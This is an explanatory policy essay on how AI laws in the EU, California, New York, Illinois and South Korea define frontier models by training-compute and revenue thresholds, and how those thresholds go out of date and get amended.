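# How laws update their definitions of AI and their thresholds over time

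## What AI thresholds do in law and who can change them

A threshold in AI law is a number above which the law applies to a model or company, or imposes more duties on it. The best-known thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois passed in 2025 and 2026 all have one. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, had one before any of the three states did. A compute threshold starts to become outdated as soon as a legislature sets it, because developers keep training larger models and finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. The laws differ a good deal in who decides whether to change it.

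### Why a law needs a line

The duties are heavy enough that few legislators would want to impose them on everyone who trains a model. A graduate student training a small chatbot, for example, could not meet them all, and requiring her to would not make anyone safer. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. Every developer under the law, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

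California's legislature stated its aim in the opening findings of SB 53, which is to follow the most advanced research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the definitions are meant to pick out a select set of developers with the most resource-intensive models.

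California sets two thresholds. A company that trains a broadly usable model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also provide the framework and the risk summaries.

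Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities". Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it has them. The European Commission can also put a model in the category by its own decision, with or without an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A model can therefore come under the heavier rules in the EU without exceeding the compute threshold, which isn't possible in California.

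### What a FLOP is, and why laws count them

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Executive Order 14110, the American order of 2023, defined it slightly more broadly as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (AGORA's copy, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). The order and the three state laws also count integer operations, which closes a gap, since chips can do some of the work of training in whole numbers. Article 51 mentions only floating-point operations.

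People easily confuse a FLOP count, which is a total, with a computing speed, because both are quoted in powers of ten. The executive order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

Engineers have a rule of thumb for a language model that uses all its parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on every piece of text:

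training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. Take an imaginary model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Six times 10^12 times 1.7 × 10^13 is about 1.02 × 10^26, just over California's line. With 16 trillion tokens the same model comes to 9.6 × 10^25 and stays under it.

The same total can also be calculated from the hardware. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for 2 dollars an hour (assumed but roughly plausible figures), then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about 139 million dollars, and 10^25 operations cost a tenth of that. The first version of New York's law defined a frontier model by both compute and money, as one with more than 10^26 operations *and* a compute cost above 100 million dollars, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible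 AI Safety and Education Act*.

SB 53's findings don't explain why the law uses compute as its threshold, but the statute lists factors that California's Department of Technology must weigh before recommending a new definition, and these are also a fairly good way to judge the current one. One factor is whether a developer can know before training starts that the law will apply. Compute does well here because a developer has to plan and pay for a training run in advance, and SB 53 already covers a company that "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. A model's capabilities, by contrast, can't be tested until the model exists. Another factor is simplicity, and compute does well on this too because it can be calculated with a single multiplication.

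Compute does less well on the last item, whether outsiders can check the answer. To do the calculations above, an outsider needs either the parameter and token counts or the number of chips and hours, which the developer may not publish. An outside estimate is probably good enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26, but it is little help in determining whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

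A model's total also depends on which operations the law counts. California, New York and Illinois all count the original training run plus later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The three state laws do not list the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions, so a model that performs better because it works longer on each answer has the same compute total under those laws as before.

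### The numbers in late 2026

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions materially identical. Illinois's governor signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*.

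South Korea sets its numerical threshold in a decree, not in the act itself. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as 10^26, alongside two vaguer criteria, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

| Law | Training compute above | Company test | Status | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
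| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP (creates a presumption) | None | In force | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above 500 million dollars, for the heavier duties | In effect since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Same as California | Large developers file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 and publish frameworks from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
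| South Korea, AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree | 10^26 FLOP, with the two further criteria | None listed | In effect since 22 January 2026, with fines mostly deferred for at least a year | International Trade Administration |
| *History:* US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | No longer in force | AGORA |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the others, so a developer who trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations meets the EU's presumption but stays below the thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. The executive order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Its drafters evidently thought that a small model trained on biological data could be as worrying as a very large one trained on ordinary text, which means they accepted that compute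 measures danger only roughly.

### Models on the wrong side of the line

Any threshold of this sort will over-capture, covering some models the law was not meant for, and under-capture, missing some that it was meant for.

As an example of over-capture, suppose a company with $40 million in revenue trains a writing assistant called Heron in 2029, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose also that the leading models by then use a hundred times as much, and that Heron can do nothing dangerous that a dozen free models can't. The company would still be a frontier developer under California law, so it would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The revenue test would exempt it from the framework and risk summary requirements, which reduces the over-capture but doesn't eliminate it.

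Wren, a hypothetical model, illustrates under-capture. Its developer trains it with only 4 × 10^24 operations by using distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Wren gives expert-level help with building a biological weapon, the first item in California's definition of catastrophic risk, yet it falls below every general threshold in the table. The European Commission could still designate it by decision if it met the Act's criteria. California has no such power, but its legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

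A legislature that wants to cover Wren but not Heron has to change something besides the threshold. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, the law would no longer cover Heron, but it still would not cover Wren. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover Wren, but the law would still cover Heron, along with a great many models that are as harmless as Heron.

### What an update can change

An update can change a threshold's number, the quantity it measures, or the wording of the definition around it. New York's experience suggests that changing the quantity or the wording can matter as much as changing the number, which is what people usually mean by "updating the threshold." The state rewrote its law before it took effect but kept the number at 10^26.

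New York has changed how it decides which AI companies count as "large developers". In the version of its law that the governor signed in December 2025, a large developer was one that had spent more than 100 million dollars on compute in total. The amended version, which the legislature finished passing in March 2026, counts revenue instead, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. A start-up that has spent 250 million dollars training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but has sold almost nothing was a large developer under the first version, but is now an ordinary frontier developer, with lighter duties, until its sales pass 500 million dollars. South Korea decides which foreign AI companies need a local representative partly by their number of users, with a threshold of one million a day.

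New York also changed the wording of its definition. Under the first version, a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if its own compute cost more than 5 million dollars. At the chip prices assumed earlier, Wren's training costs about 5.6 million dollars, so Wren would have been a frontier model if its teacher was one. Its developer would have owed duties only after spending more than 100 million dollars on compute overall. The amended definition has no distillation clause, and Wren falls outside it.

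The wording that survived is still ambiguous. The three state laws count the original training run together with later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the natural reading seems to be that the second company now has a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Its lawyers would presumably argue that the first run shouldn't count because another company did it. A short amendment could settle the question without changing the threshold.

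### Who can make the change

Six kinds of actor, if a formula counts as one, can move a threshold or change its effect.

- A legislature can rewrite the number, the quantity and the words alike by passing an amending law, as New York's did.
- An executive body with delegated power can issue a binding new number without a new statute, as the European Commission can for the thresholds in Article 51 and as South Korea's government can by amending its decree.
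- An agency that serves as adviser can recommend a change and then has to wait for the legislature, which is the position of California's Department of Technology, whose first report is due by 1 January 2027.
- A guidance writer, usually the authority that enforces the law, can explain how to count and where doubtful cases fall, but has to leave the number alone.
- A standards body can shift a legal line from outside government, if the law refers to its document in a way that takes in later editions.
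- A formula, such as one tenth of the largest known training run, moves the line with no new decision by anybody, though none of the thresholds in the table works like this.

The National Law Review infers from California's yearly review that the scope of SB 53 "will likely evolve over time". It may, but the statute only requires the Department of Technology to write a report and gives it no power to act on it. New York and Illinois also ask an agency to recommend updates each year, starting in 2028 and 2029. New York's agency, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can also adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. The clause that grants this power does not mention the compute figure of 10^26, and a rule changing that figure would contradict the statute.

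## How a fixed compute number goes out of date

Anyone with the power to change a compute threshold will find it hard to decide whether to raise or lower it. Training runs are growing, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but they are also becoming more efficient, which is a reason to lower it.

### Larger training runs

The compute that developers use to train the largest language models has been growing about fivefold a year. The *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated on 5 November 2026, gives this rate, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same yearly rate. Epoch's figure in May 2025 was 4.6× a year. At either rate, the compute used for the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half.

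OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and was the first model in Epoch's data to exceed 10^26. Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 23 months later, which works out to growth of about 5× a year.

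Epoch AI also keeps a list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The list has 33 models, and Epoch has found 22 more that it believes are below that level but can't confidently rule out. Only two of the 33 exceed 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the counts above 10^25 and 10^26 are minimums for late 2026. The count above 10^26 is probably far too low, since Epoch's median projection was around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

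The total of 33 is also less certain than it looks. Epoch labels nine of the estimates high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. If a developer has published the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and the training time, Epoch can calculate the model's compute directly. If the developer has published neither, Epoch often estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

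Even so, the list shows that the threshold is starting to capture too many models. GPT-4 was the world's leading model when it passed 10^25. The models that Epoch puts between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25 now include Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Some of these may deserve a regulator's attention, but few people would call any of them a frontier model. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

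### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency works in the other direction. Researchers measure it by comparing how much training compute a developer needs to reach the same level of ability from one year to the next. If the compute needed falls to a third, efficiency has improved 3× a year. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since better training data seems to account for much of the gain. Researchers agree that the rate is fast, but their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

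The estimate of about 3× a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. They used scores on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of text that researchers use to test how well a model predicts the next word. The compute needed for a given score halved every eight to nine months, according to a summary of the result in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That is 2.5 to 2.8× a year, which people usually round up to 3×.

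The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, and it is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× for it. The post's author admits that their own earlier paper assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false, and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower as a result.

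Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached about 6× by a different route. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which let them compare old and new models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Estimating k requires families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series with four models in each, and their average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each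 year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9.

The estimate depends heavily on which of those twelve models k comes from. With k from Llama 2 alone it is 4× a year, and with k from Llama 3.1 alone it is 20×. The full range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. Ho and colleagues say they are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

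The highest of the estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten benchmarks. Within each group, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute to see how fast the record fell. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of which groups were most reliable was about 60×.

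Some of the individual lines have slopes that are hard to believe, such as 2× a year and almost 30,000× a year. A commenter argued that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the high result, because their developers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, so those two models explain only part of the high figure. His overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

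Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly anyone can reproduce an existing ability, and he lets the later developer learn from the earlier developer's model. Ho and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled, because they want to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run. Their choice makes sense for predicting how fast the frontier will advance. But catch-up seems the better measure for under-capture, because a dangerous ability below the threshold is equally dangerous however its developer achieved it. Even Scher's critic agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. Epoch's post gives an estimate of about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though its author adds that the guess might change from one day to the next.

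Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year, it will drop to 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log r years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | The 2024 paper | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
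| 16× | Scher, median | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 0.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At the slowest of these rates, an ability that first appeared in a model trained with compute at California's threshold needs only slightly more than the EU's threshold two years later. At 6× or more, it needs much less compute than either threshold. The lower rows need some caution because nobody has shown that such rates persist for two years, and because the calculation assumes that one rate applies to models of every size.

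The rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result may well depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result in a training run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If gains grow with scale like this, small developers have benefited much less from better methods than large ones have. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the paper's estimate for models of 10^23 FLOP, a little over 2× a year, is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test whether the rate depends on scale. A legislator who applies any of these rates at 10^26 FLOP is also extrapolating.

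The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025. Epoch estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored 65.9 on Scher's index. Grok-3, released seven months earlier, scored between 45 and 50 with about 120 times as much compute. On these figures, Grok-3 is above every general threshold now in force and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is below all of them, even though DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did better on the tests. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, since Grok-3 may have been unusually inefficient and Scher scored models that reason before answering at their most expensive setting. But the gap in compute is so large that the mismatch would probably remain after correcting for both.

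### Compute that the total leaves out

Some of these gains come from better methods, and some come from compute that the usual total leaves out. Distillation is the simplest case, because people normally count the compute for the smaller model but not for the larger one that served as its teacher. Epoch's post gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the student took 3% of that, the student's total would be 6 × 10^24, under both the EU's and California's thresholds. The larger model's compute is also left out when it generates training text for a smaller one.

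DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, R1, may be partly an example of this. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, DeepSeek came close to matching it with less training compute. Epoch's post says this is less mysterious if efficiency improves severalfold a year, "especially if there was a lot of distillation involved". Outsiders can't tell how much there was. Researchers trying to exclude distilled models from their data have the same difficulty, because developers often don't say which of their models are distilled.

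Reinforcement learning after pre-training raises a different problem, because it can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Until 2024 most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have cost 200 million dollars to pre-train and 2 million to refine could instead cost 20 million to pre-train and 2 million to refine.

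This is Epoch's main explanation for its finding that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5 six months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. GPT-5 was better at useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI could presumably have applied the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, the data and the spare compute for experiments while competitors were gaining on it.

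GPT-5's total is smaller because its training run was smaller, not because of a gap in the definitions used by California, New York and Illinois, which all count reinforcement learning. But their lists of counted training don't mention the compute a developer uses for experiments, which can be very large. Epoch AI reckons that developing GPT-5 took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to about 9 billion in 2025. According to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development.

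Inference scaling makes a model more capable by using more compute after training, when the model is answering. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times as much compute on each answer. Many of the techniques available at the time stopped helping beyond a certain amount of compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU's threshold, the 2023 executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of them covers inference.

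A company that serves millions of users can't easily afford 10,000 times the compute on every answer, but a person who wants help with one attack needs only a few good answers. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working exploits for software flaws at about 24 dollars each.

### The case for counting compute anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of proposals from 2025, recommends compute as an "initial" measure for finding the models that need closer oversight, and acknowledges that many other factors affect what a model can do. Ansari calls compute a useful pre-screen that can't be the whole of a regime. Developers know the total in advance, and defenders also argue that few companies have the money and chips to train a very large model. Tests of ability have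 reliability problems too.

Epoch's work gives this argument some support. Epoch estimates a model's compute from its test scores, and its estimates are within a factor of 2.2 on average when it compares models of similar efficiency. This would not work if test scores had little to do with compute, so compute is a fair guide to ability among models of about the same date and type. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose use of inference may change the relationship. The 33 models above 10^25 also come largely from the companies one would expect, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

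The list has no models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team, though both have built some of the most capable open models. Compute identifies the best-resourced developers tolerably well, but in 2025 it was a poor way to identify the most capable models. Epoch observed that September that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would be 6.3 × 10^25 based on GPT-4's estimated total. So when California enacted SB 53 that month, its new threshold was probably higher than the training compute of most leading models of the previous two and a half years. GPT-5 may also have been below the threshold, since Epoch's rough figure for the larger GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, although this inference would fail if that figure were too low by a factor of two.

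This could be a temporary dip. Developers were rapidly increasing the compute for reinforcement learning, by one estimate tenfold every four months, and Epoch argued that they could not keep up that pace for much more than a year before reinforcement learning became a large part of total training compute. After that, better models would again need more total compute, so Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more than GPT-4.5. If Epoch was right, thresholds that count reinforcement learning will identify the leading models better in 2026 than they did in 2025, and thresholds that count only pre-training will do worse.

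Even a return to larger training runs would not stop a fixed threshold from missing models it should cover. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. It bases this on open models that can run on a personal computer. A threshold can therefore identify the first company to reach a dangerous ability but miss the many that reach it a year later.

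### Why one number can't do both jobs

A legislature might want its threshold to follow the frontier, so that the law always covers only the few largest models. With training runs growing 5× a year, the threshold would have to rise at the same rate. Or the legislature might want the threshold to mark a constant level of ability, such as the point at which a model gives real help with a biological weapon. The threshold would then have to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient.

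Suppose one threshold follows the frontier, another marks a constant ability, and both start at 10^26. After two years, the first should be 2.5 × 10^27. If efficiency improves 6× a year, the second should be 2.8 × 10^24, so the two are 900 times apart. At 3× a year they are 225 times apart, and at 16× they are 6,400 times apart. If the legislature leaves the number at 10^26, the law covers models with as little as a twenty-fifth of the largest model's compute. At 6× a year, it also misses models that have the original ability but took between 2.8 × 10^24 and 10^26 to train. The legislature could use better estimates of efficiency to measure the gap between the two thresholds, but not to close it.

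Choosing the second job and lowering the number on a schedule would impose duties on a great many harmless models in order to reach a few dangerous ones. The number would have to follow the most efficient developer, so it would also cover all the less efficient ones. If it fell sixfold each year, it would be about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models above 10^23 in 2017 and 127 by 2024, with another 94 that were probably above it. Most of those older models couldn't do what a well-made model of the same size would do several years later.

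*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 for models in general and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models with the extra training that lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would probably cover fewer harmless models than lowering the threshold for everyone. The lower threshold would depend on how a developer trained the model as well as how much compute the training took, and both numbers would still need updating.

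## When only the legislature can change the number

A number in a statute stays the same until the legislature passes another statute. California, New York and Illinois all set their compute thresholds in statute, and California's SB 53 gives the state's Department of Technology only an advisory role. To change the 10^26 threshold in any of these states, both chambers must pass a bill with identical wording and the governor must sign it. New York completed this process twice in twelve months for the same law.

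### New York's two versions

The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953*. She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes in its next session. New York lawyers call this follow-up law a chapter amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the negotiated fines in December, when the signed text still had much larger ones.

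The amendment, bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals the entire first version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) and replaces it with a new article.

| | First version, signed December 2025 | Replacement, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
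| Distilled model | Covered if its own compute cost more than $5 million | No separate clause |
| Who owes the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Duties for other frontier developers | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
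| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency rulemaking | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Because the first version included cost figures, the amount of computing a model needed to be covered would have risen without any amendment as computing got cheaper, though probably much more slowly than training runs are growing. A developer had to price its final training run at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so the $100 million test would have made no difference at first. If prices halved, the same operations would cost about $70 million, and a model would need 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered.

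Falling prices would also have weakened the distillation clause. The hypothetical Wren cost about $5.6 million to train, so a price drop of just over 10% would have put a similar model outside the law. The clause also applied only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, which a developer's lawyers could dispute.

The $100 million test for a large developer mattered only for companies that made nothing but distilled models, because anyone who had trained a frontier model of the main kind had already spent that much on it. If each distilled model cost $6 million, a company would have had no duties under the law until it had trained seventeen of them.

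None of the ten legislative findings that open Bill 8828 explains why the cost test or the distillation clause was removed. The most likely reason is that New York wanted to match California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes the final version as conforming to California's law on which models it covers.

### What the state agencies can do

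New York's new office can make rules to implement the act, but it has no express power over the definitions. The legislature did expressly let the office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as New York's, which developers can then follow instead. The office has to withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. The act grants no similar power over the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, so a court would probably strike down a rule that changed either of them.

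The office might still affect cases close to the threshold. The compute total includes "material modifications" to an earlier model, and a rule explaining which modifications are material could determine whether a model at 9.8 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold. For larger changes, the office has only its yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders.

Illinois's law gives the equivalent job to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The bill that the state senate passed in May 2026, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, puts both thresholds in its definitions. Neither the definitions nor the section on the agency's yearly report lets the agency change them. The agency can accept compliance with a federal law instead of the state act only if the federal requirements, including those on independent audits, are substantially equivalent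 or stricter.

Another Illinois bill with the same title, *SB3312*, would have had the state's technology department review the definitions and recommend updates, but those recommendations would only have been advisory.

### How fast a legislature can move

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, is a useful test of speed because it had to pass through a much larger legislative system. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Two advisory committees gave opinions in March and May 2026, Parliament voted on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the text on 29 June. The final act is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal.

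BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* lists New York's amendment as signed on 27 March 2026. Illinois legislators used a placeholder bill, which BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* records as introduced in January 2025 under the caption "BUSINESS-TECH". Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* later replaced everything after the bill's opening formula with the AI text. The bill left the senate on 21 May 2026 and completed its passage on 29 May.

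| Law | Start | End | Days | Growth of the largest training run at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first version | Introduced 27 March 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 | 267 | 3.2× |
| RAISE Act, replacement | Introduced 8 January 2026 | Signed 27 March 2026 | 78 | 1.4× |
| Illinois SB 315 | Left the senate 21 May 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 46 | 1.2× |
| Digital Omnibus | Proposed 19 November 2025 | In force 27 July 2026 | 250 | 3.0× |

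These times are shorter than one might expect, but they exclude the months or years before anyone files a bill. Suppose New York's legislature waits for the state office's first report in January 2028, introduces a bill the same day, and takes as long as it did with the first version. The new number would become law in late September 2028. By then, at fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would be more than 50 times as large as when Hochul signed the amendment.

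Both amending laws also faced deadlines. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and it came into force six days before the original date. New York's first version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after signature. The Assembly passed the replacement on 11 March, but the governor signed it eight days after the deadline, so the first version may technically have been in force for about a week.

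An outdated compute threshold creates no such deadline for legislators, because the law keeps working, though imperfectly.

The Omnibus substantially rewrote the AI Act in 2026 but kept the EU's compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. None of its 43 numbered amendments changes Article 51 or Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for putting a model in the systemic-risk category by decision. Legislators may have seen no need to act, since the Commission can already amend the threshold itself.

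### Review clauses and sunset clauses

A review clause requires someone to reassess a law by a set date. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must assess every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need amending. This yearly assessment doesn't cover Article 51. The Commission must also report on the whole regulation by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, proposing amendments where appropriate.

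Most of this duty falls on the Commission because Parliament and the Council generally can't amend an EU law until the Commission proposes a change. The clause doesn't force Parliament or the Council to vote, and the existing numbers stay in force if the Commission reports late or says no change is needed.

The yearly review may have had some effect already. The Omnibus cites it as background to a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. But the same passage describes widespread use of such systems and an "urgent need" for a ban, so legislators would probably have acted without a review clause. It is hard to imagine similar public pressure over a compute threshold.

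A sunset clause is much harsher, because the law or part of it expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This gives legislators a deadline for updating an outdated threshold, which they otherwise lack. But if they missed the deadline and the whole RAISE Act expired, the largest developers would be free of its duties along with the small ones. If only the 10^26 figure expired, nobody could tell which models the act covered. A workable clause would need a fallback number, and legislators who liked that number would have little reason to agree on anything else.

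Neither version of New York's law has a sunset clause. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have come close to having one, since it would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for developers of frontier models. But that depends on federal action, and it would not make Illinois reconsider an outdated threshold.

The Omnibus also contains a time limit with the opposite default. It gives the Commission three new five-year powers to adopt delegated acts, two under the AI Act and one under the EU's machinery regulation. All three renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on how it has used them.

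### Is a fixed number a good idea?

One advantage of fixed numbers is that the people who choose them answer to voters. Whether a company with $40 million in revenue should owe safety duties is partly a political choice, and it is reasonable to want elected legislators to make it on the record. New York's legislators did vote on the final text, but its main terms came from negotiations with the governor after the legislature had passed a quite different bill, and most members could only accept or reject the deal. Illinois's use of a placeholder bill raises a similar doubt. The bill had existed for well over a year, but the public could not have known from its title that it would become an AI safety law.

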